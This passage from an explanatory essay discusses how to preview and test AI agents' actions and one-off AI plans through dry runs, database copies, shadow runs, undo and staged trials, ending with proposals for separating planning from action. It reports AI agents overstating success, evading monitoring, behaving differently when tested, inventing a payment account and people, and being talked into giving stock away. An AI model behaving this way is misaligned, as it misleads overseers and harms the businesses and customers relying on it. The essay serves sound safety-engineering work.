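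Changing the activations is more informative than reading them, because researchers can keep the task the same and see whether behaviour changes, which gives an estimate of *b* − *a*. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side, models mentioned testing more. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing test-aware reasoning could increase covert actions, so an ordinary test may have made those models look safer than they were. But a strong push can damage a model. One of Heidari's models began returning empty answers, so researchers need to check that damage did not cause the change in behaviour. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

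### Checking behaviour after release

The closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road is to examine what an AI system does in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe overstatement of success and severe attempts to evade monitoring each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions, or roughly 170. That is enough to check whether a test before release had predicted a similar rate.

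Real failures can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, then turned the failures into new tests. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is better evidence that the tests work than how realistic they look.

But monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun, and some failures are hard to see. For example, an agent may convincingly claim to have finished a job when it hasn't. Developers often use another AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Reviewers should therefore also check results without relying on the agent's account, for example by confirming that the tests it reported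 as passing still exist and still pass. If a plan is carried out only once, even a reliable check may come too late, because there is no later run to correct.

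## Previewing an AI agent's actions before they take effect

Developers can check many of a software agent's actions before they take effect. The agent's tools can list the changes the agent is about to make, or the agent can work on a copy of the live data. It can also propose actions while a person does the real job. Another option is to let the agent act at once but keep a way to undo the result. Suppose a furniture shop has an agent that manages its orders, prices and customer messages.

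### Listing the changes first

In a dry run, a tool lists what a command would change without changing anything. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to cancel unpaid orders more than 30 days old. The agent writes a command, and the dry run lists 212 orders. The owner expected about 20 and sees that the command selects all orders more than 30 days old, including paid ones. The agent corrects the command, a second dry run lists 19 orders, and the owner lets the command run.

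A dry run, which lists a command's changes without making them, is good at catching a wrong target or far too wide a scope. It works less well when one step depends on another. If cancelling 19 orders frees 19 chairs, and the next step puts free chairs on sale, a dry run of both steps won't show those chairs going on sale, because it hasn't cancelled the orders. It can also miss what other programs do in response, such as emailing every customer whose order disappears. The list should come from the software that will make the changes, because the agent's own description of its command may repeat the command's mistake.

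### Running the actions in a copy

If the agent works in a copy of the database, its second step can build on its first. Its tools and passwords don't give it access to the live data. A program then compares the copy before and after, and checks that no paid order has disappeared and that every chair is either in stock or assigned to a customer. If the check passes, the shop commits the changes, which means making them in the live database. It should do this by replaying the recorded commands, because an agent asked to do the job again may do it differently.

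The shop can't copy its bank or its customers. Testing a refund in the copy requires a stand-in for the bank, and if the stand-in approves every refund, nobody learns what the agent does when the real bank refuses one. A reviewer can read an email in a test outbox but can't tell how the customer would reply.

The live data can also change while someone is reviewing the result:

| Time | Event | Chairs in the live database | Chairs in the copy |
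|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The shop makes the copy | 12 | 12 |
| 10:02 | The agent assigns 10 chairs to a school | 12 | 2 |
| 10:12 | A customer buys 5 chairs online | 7 | 2 |
| 10:20 | The owner approves the agent's change | 7 | 2 |

If the shop writes the copy's figure into the live database, the record will show 2 chairs left, even though the shop had only 12 chairs and has promised 15. If it instead replays the command to subtract 10, the record will show −3, which is at least obviously wrong.

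The shop can prevent both errors by attaching a condition to the change. The database accepts the change only if at least 10 chairs are still in stock, and it checks the stock and writes the change in a single step so that no purchase can happen in between. At 10:20 there are 7 chairs left, so the database rejects the change and the agent has to plan again. A stricter condition, that the stock is still exactly 12, would also work here, but it would reject the change even if a customer had bought only one chair.

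Shorter reviews also leave less time for the records to change. If someone changes the relevant records once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change is 28 per cent during a 20-minute review and 8 per cent during a 5-minute one. The shop could instead reserve the chairs during the review, but then other customers couldn't buy them. The problem is harder when several agents work on the same records. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping such shared data consistent among the field's open problems.

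### Predicting the outcome or observing it

Developers who have no suitable copy can ask a language model to predict an action's results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with agents based on four models. In HarnessAudit, the agents did simulated digital jobs, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and data they could use and where information could go. In IS-Bench, they did simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

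Each agent worked in three separate settings, with no predictions, optional predictions or compulsory predictions. In the optional setting, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the compulsory setting, a gate sent back any action whose predicted risk was too high, then checked the revised action in the same way. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor.

For three of the models, the researchers also replaced the prediction with an observed result. They ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the current state, checked the outcome against the safety rules, and gave the gate the result. The table shows HarnessAudit scores out of 100, first for safety and then for task completion. An agent loses safety points for breaking the rules on tools, data and information.

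| Agent's model | No prediction | Optional prediction | Compulsory prediction | Action run in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 | Not reported |

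A 2-point difference in the table could be chance, because Qwen's safety score without predictions was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs. Running the action in a copy was clearly safer than predicting its outcome only for Gemini, which scored 10 points higher with the copy. For Qwen and GLM, the two methods were about equally safe.

The copy showed the result of only one action at a time, under the safety checks available, and agents still broke rules later in the task. The copies were also unusually good because the researchers could restore the state of the simulated tasks, which a shop can't do with its bank's systems.

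The compulsory gate raised every model's safety score in HarnessAudit. In the household tasks, it raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe only for Gemini, from 20 to 33 per cent. For GLM, the share fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The gate also increased the average amount of text the models processed per task in HarnessAudit, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens (word fragments).

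Optional predictions helped little in HarnessAudit. Agents requested a prediction in 25 to 47 per cent of tasks and usually changed their next action, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one. Some used a favourable prediction mainly as reassurance. One agent requested a prediction because it was about to make an irreversible compliance filing. The predicted risk was zero, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

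In a separate test of seven models as predictors, many were worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead, even when their overall accuracy hardly fell. Most actions are safe, so missed risks have little effect on overall accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanations in the predictions given to Qwen with unrelated text, which raised its safety score to 88.6 and lowered its completion score to 71.9. They conclude that an agent can become safer without using what a prediction contains. However, the gate still had the original judgement of whether each action was risky, so the result shows only that the explanation was unnecessary for safety. When they reversed the judgements as well, Qwen scored 90.1 for safety but only 13.7 for completion. A gate's safety score therefore means little without the completion score, because an agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules.

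A good warning can fail to prevent a risky action, as happened in one simulated household run. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulation provided no way to do that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor this time rated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, so the gate allowed it although the strip was still on.

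### Approving a plan on paper

A person can also review an agent's plan before the agent starts. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that agents write a complete plan before acting on any task that needs more than one or two tool calls. One benefit is that malicious instructions on a web page the agent reads later can't add steps to the fixed plan, although they can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next. The guide also recommends that a person approve each irreversible action and, for the most critical systems, that an expert approve the whole plan.

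Approval is only useful if people notice bad plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a trip. Three of the plans had flaws. Between 79 and 97 per cent of the participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. One flawed plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them.

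Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help. On the task with two transactions, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But on the three tasks that started with a plan rated 5 out of 5, it lowered the average rating to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Del Rosario and colleagues cite this experiment when they advise people to leave the planning to the agent and supervise its execution, and they say users are effective at catching errors at that stage. The experiment gives weaker support for this than they suggest, because supervising each step significantly improved results on only one of the six tasks. On that task, success rose from 6 to 23 per cent among people with unedited plans. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each correct result, so an expert reviewing a large payment might be more careful.

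A reviewer would probably catch more mistakes with a dry run that lists the payments, because a missing payment is easier to see in a list than in a plausible paragraph. The shop can also measure how often its reviewers miss errors by occasionally giving them plans with known mistakes and counting how many they approve.

### Proposals beside a human worker

The agent can also draft actions while a person does the real job. Suppose a customer complains that a €300 table arrived scratched. The agent logs a proposal for a full refund. The worker, who can't see the proposal, offers €50, and the customer accepts. After a few weeks, reviewers can use these records to see how often the agent misreads the shop's rules or lacks information, such as what a customer said on the phone.

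As in any shadow run, the log doesn't show what would have followed the agent's own action. This gap grows with every message, because the customer is answering the worker. Suppose each of the agent's replies had a 10 per cent chance of changing what the customer wrote next. After ten replies, there would be a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that the recorded conversation matched the one the agent would have had. Even if all ten of the agent's proposals look sensible, more often than not some of them belong to a conversation it would not have had.

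tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* makes this argument about replacing one language model with another. Even if 97 per cent of the new model's replies closely resemble the old one's, its users may need more messages to solve their problems, or give up sooner. The article offers no data of its own, but the reasoning is sound. It recommends using a shadow run to find crashes and badly formed output, and then measuring how many tasks users complete when a few of them receive the new model's replies. If live exposure is too risky, another language model can play the user for the next several turns. The result then depends on how well that model imitates users, including dishonest ones.

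### Acting now and undoing later

With undo, the agent acts on the live system immediately, and the software keeps the information needed to reverse each action. At 14:00 the shop's agent mistakenly cuts the price of a table from €300 to €240. The owner notices at 16:00 and restores the old price, but six customers have already bought the table. The shop must either lose €360 in revenue or cancel six orders and upset the customers. This method can expose mistakes that depend on real reactions, but undo restores only the software's records, not what customers have already done in response.

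The undo can also do damage. If a colleague had raised the price to €320 at 15:00, restoring the €300 saved an hour earlier would overwrite the new price. Like a commit, an undo should first check that the record still holds the value the agent wrote.

The shop can delay some actions that it can't reverse. An outbox that holds emails for ten minutes gives the owner time to stop one, and a refund can wait until someone checks the day's list in the evening. These delays help only if someone looks at the outbox or the list.

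### A simulated vending business and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried an agent in a simulated business before a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business run by an agent. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, but customers' purchases are calculated only by a formula, using the price, the weather, the day and the choice of products.

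The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. In one run it sold nothing. It treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius, and employees could buy goods and message the agent. The shop was only partly real, because Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler and the agent's emails went only to them. Anthropic reports that customers talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account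 it had made up.

These failures arose in conversations with customers, which the simulation didn't include. Simulated customers could decline to buy, but they couldn't haggle or ask where to send the money.

The simulation had given some warning that an agent could also lose track of what is real. In the shop, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The two settings aren't exactly comparable, because the shop used a different model and different tools.

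Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent still couldn't pay for stock without a person's approval.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many weaknesses because they used the same underlying model. An AI reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard if it uses the same model as the agent it reviews.

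Customers kept finding new ways to trick the two agents. The agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January, which US law bans, until an employee warned them. Another employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

When its staff began to lose interest in such tests, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. One reporter invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero, according to FlowingData (2025). Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 (the newspaper's account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*). Months of testing in a friendly office had not made it safe with a new group of customers.

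Andon Labs used what it learned from its real vending machines to improve its simulation. The new version, *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led its ranking, turning $500 into an average of about $15,500 in a simulated year. This result is strong evidence that the model can buy stock and plan ahead, but weaker evidence that it can resist manipulation by customers, because the published list of additions doesn't include people who invent company rules.

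Later trials gave agents more to manage. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, then a café in Stockholm run by another called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. A dry run would have listed an ordinary purchase of eggs, so a reviewer would have needed to know that the café had no stove to catch the mistake.

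In August 2026, the AI store manager Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. Being able to reverse such a decision is a poor safeguard, because reinstating someone doesn't erase the experience of being dismissed. Andon Labs had limited the possible harm in another way, by formally employing the shop's workers itself and guaranteeing their pay (Fortune, 2026).

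## Applying the ladder to a one-off AI plan

Suppose the water company has 12 pumping stations and wants to do most of its pumping at night, when electricity is cheap. It asks an AI agent how to make the change, and the agent writes a 40-step plan. The plan is a one-off because the agent wrote it for this occasion and the company will carry it out once. Dry runs and copies can preview some individual actions, but the company also needs to know whether the whole plan will work.

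### How a plan differs from a controller

The test ladder was developed for controllers, and it relies on six assumptions that usually hold for them.

A controller stays the same while engineers test it. A written plan can also stay fixed, but a fixed plan is of little use when something unexpected happens. Del Rosario and colleagues warn that it becomes a liability if it is flawed and the agent cannot re-plan. If the agent does rewrite the plan, for example after step 20, the remaining steps are new and earlier test results may not apply to them.

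A controller also acts many times during a test. The sliding table's controller computes 50 commands a second, so an hour of testing covers 180,000 of them, whereas the plan runs only once. By the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule, one clean run shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the plan's failure rate is below 95 per cent, because a plan that fails 95 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a single run. That run is also the execution itself, so even this weak evidence arrives only after the plan has been carried out.

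A new controller usually replaces an old one, so engineers can run the two side by side. The new pump schedule also replaces an old one, but the AI's plan for switching between them has no predecessor. The company could ask its own engineers to write a plan and compare it with the AI's. This may reveal a forgotten step, but it doesn't show how either plan would turn out.

The next assumption is that someone has checked the model of the plant. The company's computer model of the flows and pressures in its pipes matches years of measurements, but all of those measurements come from the old schedule. The new schedule pumps more water at night than the company ever has, so the model may be outside its validated envelope, like a flight simulator past the stall.

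Engineers can test a controller in limited trials. Part of the plan can be tested the same way, since one station can change before the others, but scrapping a pump cannot.

Testing a controller pays for itself over years of use, but testing a one-off plan has to do so in a single use. That is still possible if the stakes are high. If a rehearsal costs €20,000 and cuts the chance of a €1 million failure from 5 to 2 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by €30,000. But the company would have to guess both percentages, because it has never carried out this plan before.

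### Testing the planner

The agent that wrote the plan is much more like a controller than the plan is, because its developers can keep one version unchanged and it can write plans for hundreds of similar jobs. The company could describe 300 changes to water networks, have the agent plan each one, and run the plans in simulation. If all 300 succeed, the 3/*n* rule again gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate, but only for such jobs in that simulation. The results are also evidence about the agent's later plans, which makes the tests easier to justify.

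The difficulty is deciding which jobs count as similar. Companies are most likely to want a special plan when a job is unusual. If the agent fails on 1 per cent of ordinary jobs and 30 per cent of unusual ones, and only 2 per cent of the test jobs are unusual, its overall failure rate is about 1.6 per cent. That figure is far too low for a company with an unusual job. Testers can include more unusual jobs, but only if they know what makes a job unusual for this agent. The result would also be misleading if the agent planned more carefully whenever it recognised a test.

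Choosing among many plans introduces another error. Suppose the agent writes 100 plans that would each save €1 million a year, and the simulation misjudges each saving by a random amount with a standard deviation of €100,000. The plan with the best simulated result will look about €250,000 better than it is. A plan may also look the safest only because the simulation contains an error in its favour. After choosing a plan, the company should therefore check it on a second model, built by other people from separate measurements.

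A planner test also needs a way to decide whether each plan succeeded. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) distinguishes closed worlds, where a checker is largely given, from open worlds, where verification is distributed. A water company works in an open world. A simulation can check the tank levels, but a lawyer has to read the electricity contract, and customers will notice if the water tastes different. The 300 clean runs cover only what the simulation can check.

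### Splitting the plan into familiar steps

Most of the plan consists of jobs the company's staff already know. Twelve steps save a station's settings, 12 load a new schedule into a station's controller without activating it, and ten check the level sensor in a tank. If staff make a mistake in one of every 200 such steps, there is a 16 per cent chance of at least one mistake in the 34 steps. If they check each result and catch nine mistakes in ten, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 1.7 per cent.

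This argument holds even if the mistakes aren't independent, because the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the steps' failure rates. Here that sum is 34 × 0.05 per cent, or 1.7 per cent.

But the plan can fail even if every step succeeds. All 12 stations draw from one treatment works, which can deliver 900 litres per second. Each station pumps 100 litres per second, and under the old schedule no more than eight ran at once. The new schedules start all 12 when the cheap rate begins, so the stations together need 1,200 litres per second. Each schedule would pass a test at its own station. Testing all 780 pairs of the plan's 40 steps wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it appears only when ten or more stations run together.

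AI agents have shown a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that checking each action in a copy did not keep agents from breaking rules later in the task. The study's risk forecasts reached at most six actions ahead and became less reliable after the first, while the water company's plan has 40 steps. The Lunar Trailblazer spacecraft had a similar problem with conflicting command sequences.

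Supporters of splitting can reply that many interactions are easy to find if engineers list what the steps share, such as pipes, power supplies and staff. Adding up the flows shows the conflict at the treatment works, and running only nine stations at a time is a simple fix. If each station has to pump for five hours a night, the total is 60 station-hours, which nine stations at a time can complete in 6 hours and 40 minutes. That fits into a seven-hour cheap period if some stations pause partway through. But the list will include only the shared parts someone thinks of, so the company also has to test the steps together.

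### Using early steps to test later ones

Putting a trial early in the plan can provide evidence while the plan is under way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the old pipes cannot stand the higher pressure at night. Suppose also that a trial at one station would reveal such a weakness 80 per cent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the trial finds no weakness, the chance that the pipes are too weak falls to about 2 per cent.

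This helps only if the trial comes before any step that depends on strong pipes. In the agent's first draft, the company signs a new electricity contract at step 6 so that the savings begin sooner. Reviewers should move the contract to the end. They should also approve the plan in parts, each with written conditions for continuing.

When engineers stop a trial of a new controller, the old one can usually take over. Stopping a plan partway may instead leave some stations on the old schedule and some on the new one, and this mixture may work worse than either schedule alone. Before starting, the company needs to know at which points it can safely leave the network for weeks, and how to get back to one of them from any step in between.

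### Rehearsing instructions for a single use

Engineers already rehearse instructions they will use only once. NASA did this with the F-8's tapes of settings, and Boeing found the error in Starliner's jet map this way during the mission. A rehearsal can reveal a fault only if the rig includes the faulty part, which was missing from Boeing's earlier emulator.

NASA and Boeing had suitable equipment because they were running programmes with many tests. The water company has no second network, but it can connect a spare pump controller to its computer model, load the new schedule and simulate a night. Its staff can also practise restoring the old schedule, and might find that visiting all 12 stations takes five hours when the plan allows only one.

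A rehearsal is least convincing for a step without precedent, because nobody has measurements to check the model against. Engineers can often break such a step into more familiar parts. No one has run this network on the new schedule, but the engineers know how each pump behaves at full speed and can measure the pressure lost in each pipe. They still have to find out whether the parts behave the same way together.

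People's reactions are also hard to test in advance. Operators may watch a trial station so closely that they correct small problems without recording them. Customers who notice low pressure may fill baths and buckets in case the supply fails, which lowers the pressure further. The company can log every correction and continue the trial until operators are used to it. But a trial at one station can't show how a whole city would react to a shortage.

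### A test for each of the 40 steps

The table assigns the steps to rungs, with the contract moved to the end and the pumping times staggered. Steps 35 to 38 are new but reversible, and the last two steps of the plan are irreversible.

| Step | Rung | Stop rule | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–34: Save settings, load schedules, check sensors | Hardware-in-the-loop, with a spare controller and a simulated station | Stop if a setting reads back wrongly or a sensor is more than 2 cm off | Conflicts between steps that each work |
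| 35: Let one tank fall from 3 to 2 metres by day | Simulation with a year of recorded demand, then a one-week live trial | Refill the tank if it falls to 1.8 metres | Demand above anything in the record |
| 36: Run one station on the new schedule | Hardware-in-the-loop, then a two-week live trial | Restore the old schedule if the pressure leaves its agreed range | Weak pipes elsewhere |
| 37: Run three stations that share a pipe | Simulation of the shared pipe, then a two-week live trial | As for step 36, or after three complaints of cloudy water in a day | Limits that appear only with more stations |
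| 38: Run all 12 stations | Simulation of the whole network, then a live trial of one night, three nights and eight weeks | Restore the old schedule if any tank is below 2.8 metres at 6 a.m. | Heatwaves, burst pipes and power cuts that did not occur in the trial |
| 39: Sign a three-year electricity contract | Shadow mode: calculate the new bill during step 38 without signing | Do not sign if the saving is less than half the forecast | Prices and demand over three years |
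| 40: Scrap the old standby pumps | Simulation of a burst pipe, then a year with the pumps switched off but still in place | Keep the pumps if anyone needs them during the year | Emergencies too rare to occur in a year |

A small trial can't reproduce the full load on the treatment works, so step 38 has to include every station, and the company limits the trial's length instead. The trial should begin on a mild night with full tanks, which would leave several hours to restore the old schedule. This makes the first night safer, but a success would be poor evidence of how the plan would perform in a hot summer.

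Shadow mode suits the contract because calculating a bill doesn't change how much electricity the pumps use. The company can use the eight weeks of meter readings to calculate what it would have paid, but not to predict future prices. It could also pay for the right to leave the contract early. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it will have to return to daytime pumping, and being tied to the contract would then cost €2 million, this right is worth up to €100,000.

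Switching off the standby pumps is a reversible way to test scrapping them, but a year without an emergency is weak evidence that they are unnecessary. An emergency that occurs once in ten years on average has a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in any given year. If the pumps cost little to keep, the company should probably leave out step 40. Someone who wants the space might object that this lets an unlikely emergency block the plan indefinitely. Simulating a burst pipe can help settle this by showing whether the other stations could cope, but only for the emergencies that the engineers simulate.

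The company still has no failure rate for the plan as a whole, because the 1.7 per cent covers only the routine steps and there are no records for the new ones.

### Proposals that separate planning from action

The open agency model proposed by Eric Drexler of Oxford University would build this kind of review into how AI systems handle large tasks. AI models generate several plans, other models criticise and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, with independent monitoring to guide revisions. Drexler considers the model best suited to long projects with many kinds of work, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In *Role Architectures*, humans choose among the plans, which are updated in response to interim results.

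Incremental action and monitoring resemble a limited live trial. Drexler doesn't specify how large an increment may be or which result should stop the work, so the water company would have to set those limits itself and decide which tests to repeat after each revision.

Separating the roles could still leave the hardest safety problem inside the planner, because a planner that can solve a hard problem may also be able to hide a flaw from its critics. Drexler accepts that very capable models could fill any of the roles, but argues that separate roles, small steps and visible plans make failures less catastrophic even when alignment is imperfect. This is plausible for step 36, which the company can reverse, but less so for step 40. The critics also need to be independent of the planner. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving an automated verifier a different prompt, persona or model from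 the planner's. A different model is probably the safest choice, since Anthropic's two shop agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), separates modelling the world, planning against that model, and acting in real time. A verified simulator would search for ways a proposed policy could go wrong. The people affected would then receive reports on the policy and on what would happen without it, and decide together whether to deploy it.

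This proposal represents uncertainty with a set of models. If engineers don't know whether the treatment works can deliver 900 or 1,200 litres per second, they include both possibilities, and the plan has to work for either. This protects against uncertainties the engineers have identified, but not against an effect missing from every model, such as customers filling their baths. Dalrymple expects that if one of the proposal's main hypotheses is wrong, this will become apparent before deployment. For a physical plan, that expectation puts a lot of trust in the models, because some errors appear only when the plan acts on its real surroundings.

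Dalrymple developed these ideas further in a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and now regards the earlier draft as largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. If the gatekeeper could not verify that the main policy was safe, a more cautious backup policy would take over. Groups with different interests would help decide whether each deployment goes ahead. The programme would first demonstrate a learned controller in simulation and later help an organisation use such a system in its normal operations.

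The 2024 criteria for early applications are close to the ladder's assumptions. Experts should understand the system well, its behaviour should be reasonably predictable, and there should be an existing method to compare with. Pump schedules might qualify, but a plan for something nobody has done before probably would not.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models had improved faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second round of applications that combined software with physical systems, although first-round projects would continue. The £59 million programme now focuses on verification tools and cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity.

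Nora Ammann, the current programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. One possible product is a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees that others can check against a formal model. Another combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. The thesis lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application and describes progress from toy examples, through verified components and subsystems, to systems that keep working when conditions change in real use. This progression resembles a ladder, but it orders the products of verification by how close they are to deployment and includes neither shadow mode nor limited live trials.

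Guarantees and staged trials could complement each other. A proof might show that no tank will run dry at any demand up to a stated limit, as long as the treatment works delivers 900 litres per second. That would cover far more demand patterns than eight weeks of operation. The live trial in step 38 would test whether the works can deliver that much water night after night. Ammann's monitor would continue this check by comparing new measurements with the model. If the flow dropped to 800 litres per second, the proof would no longer apply, and the company could return to the old schedule before the tanks ran low.
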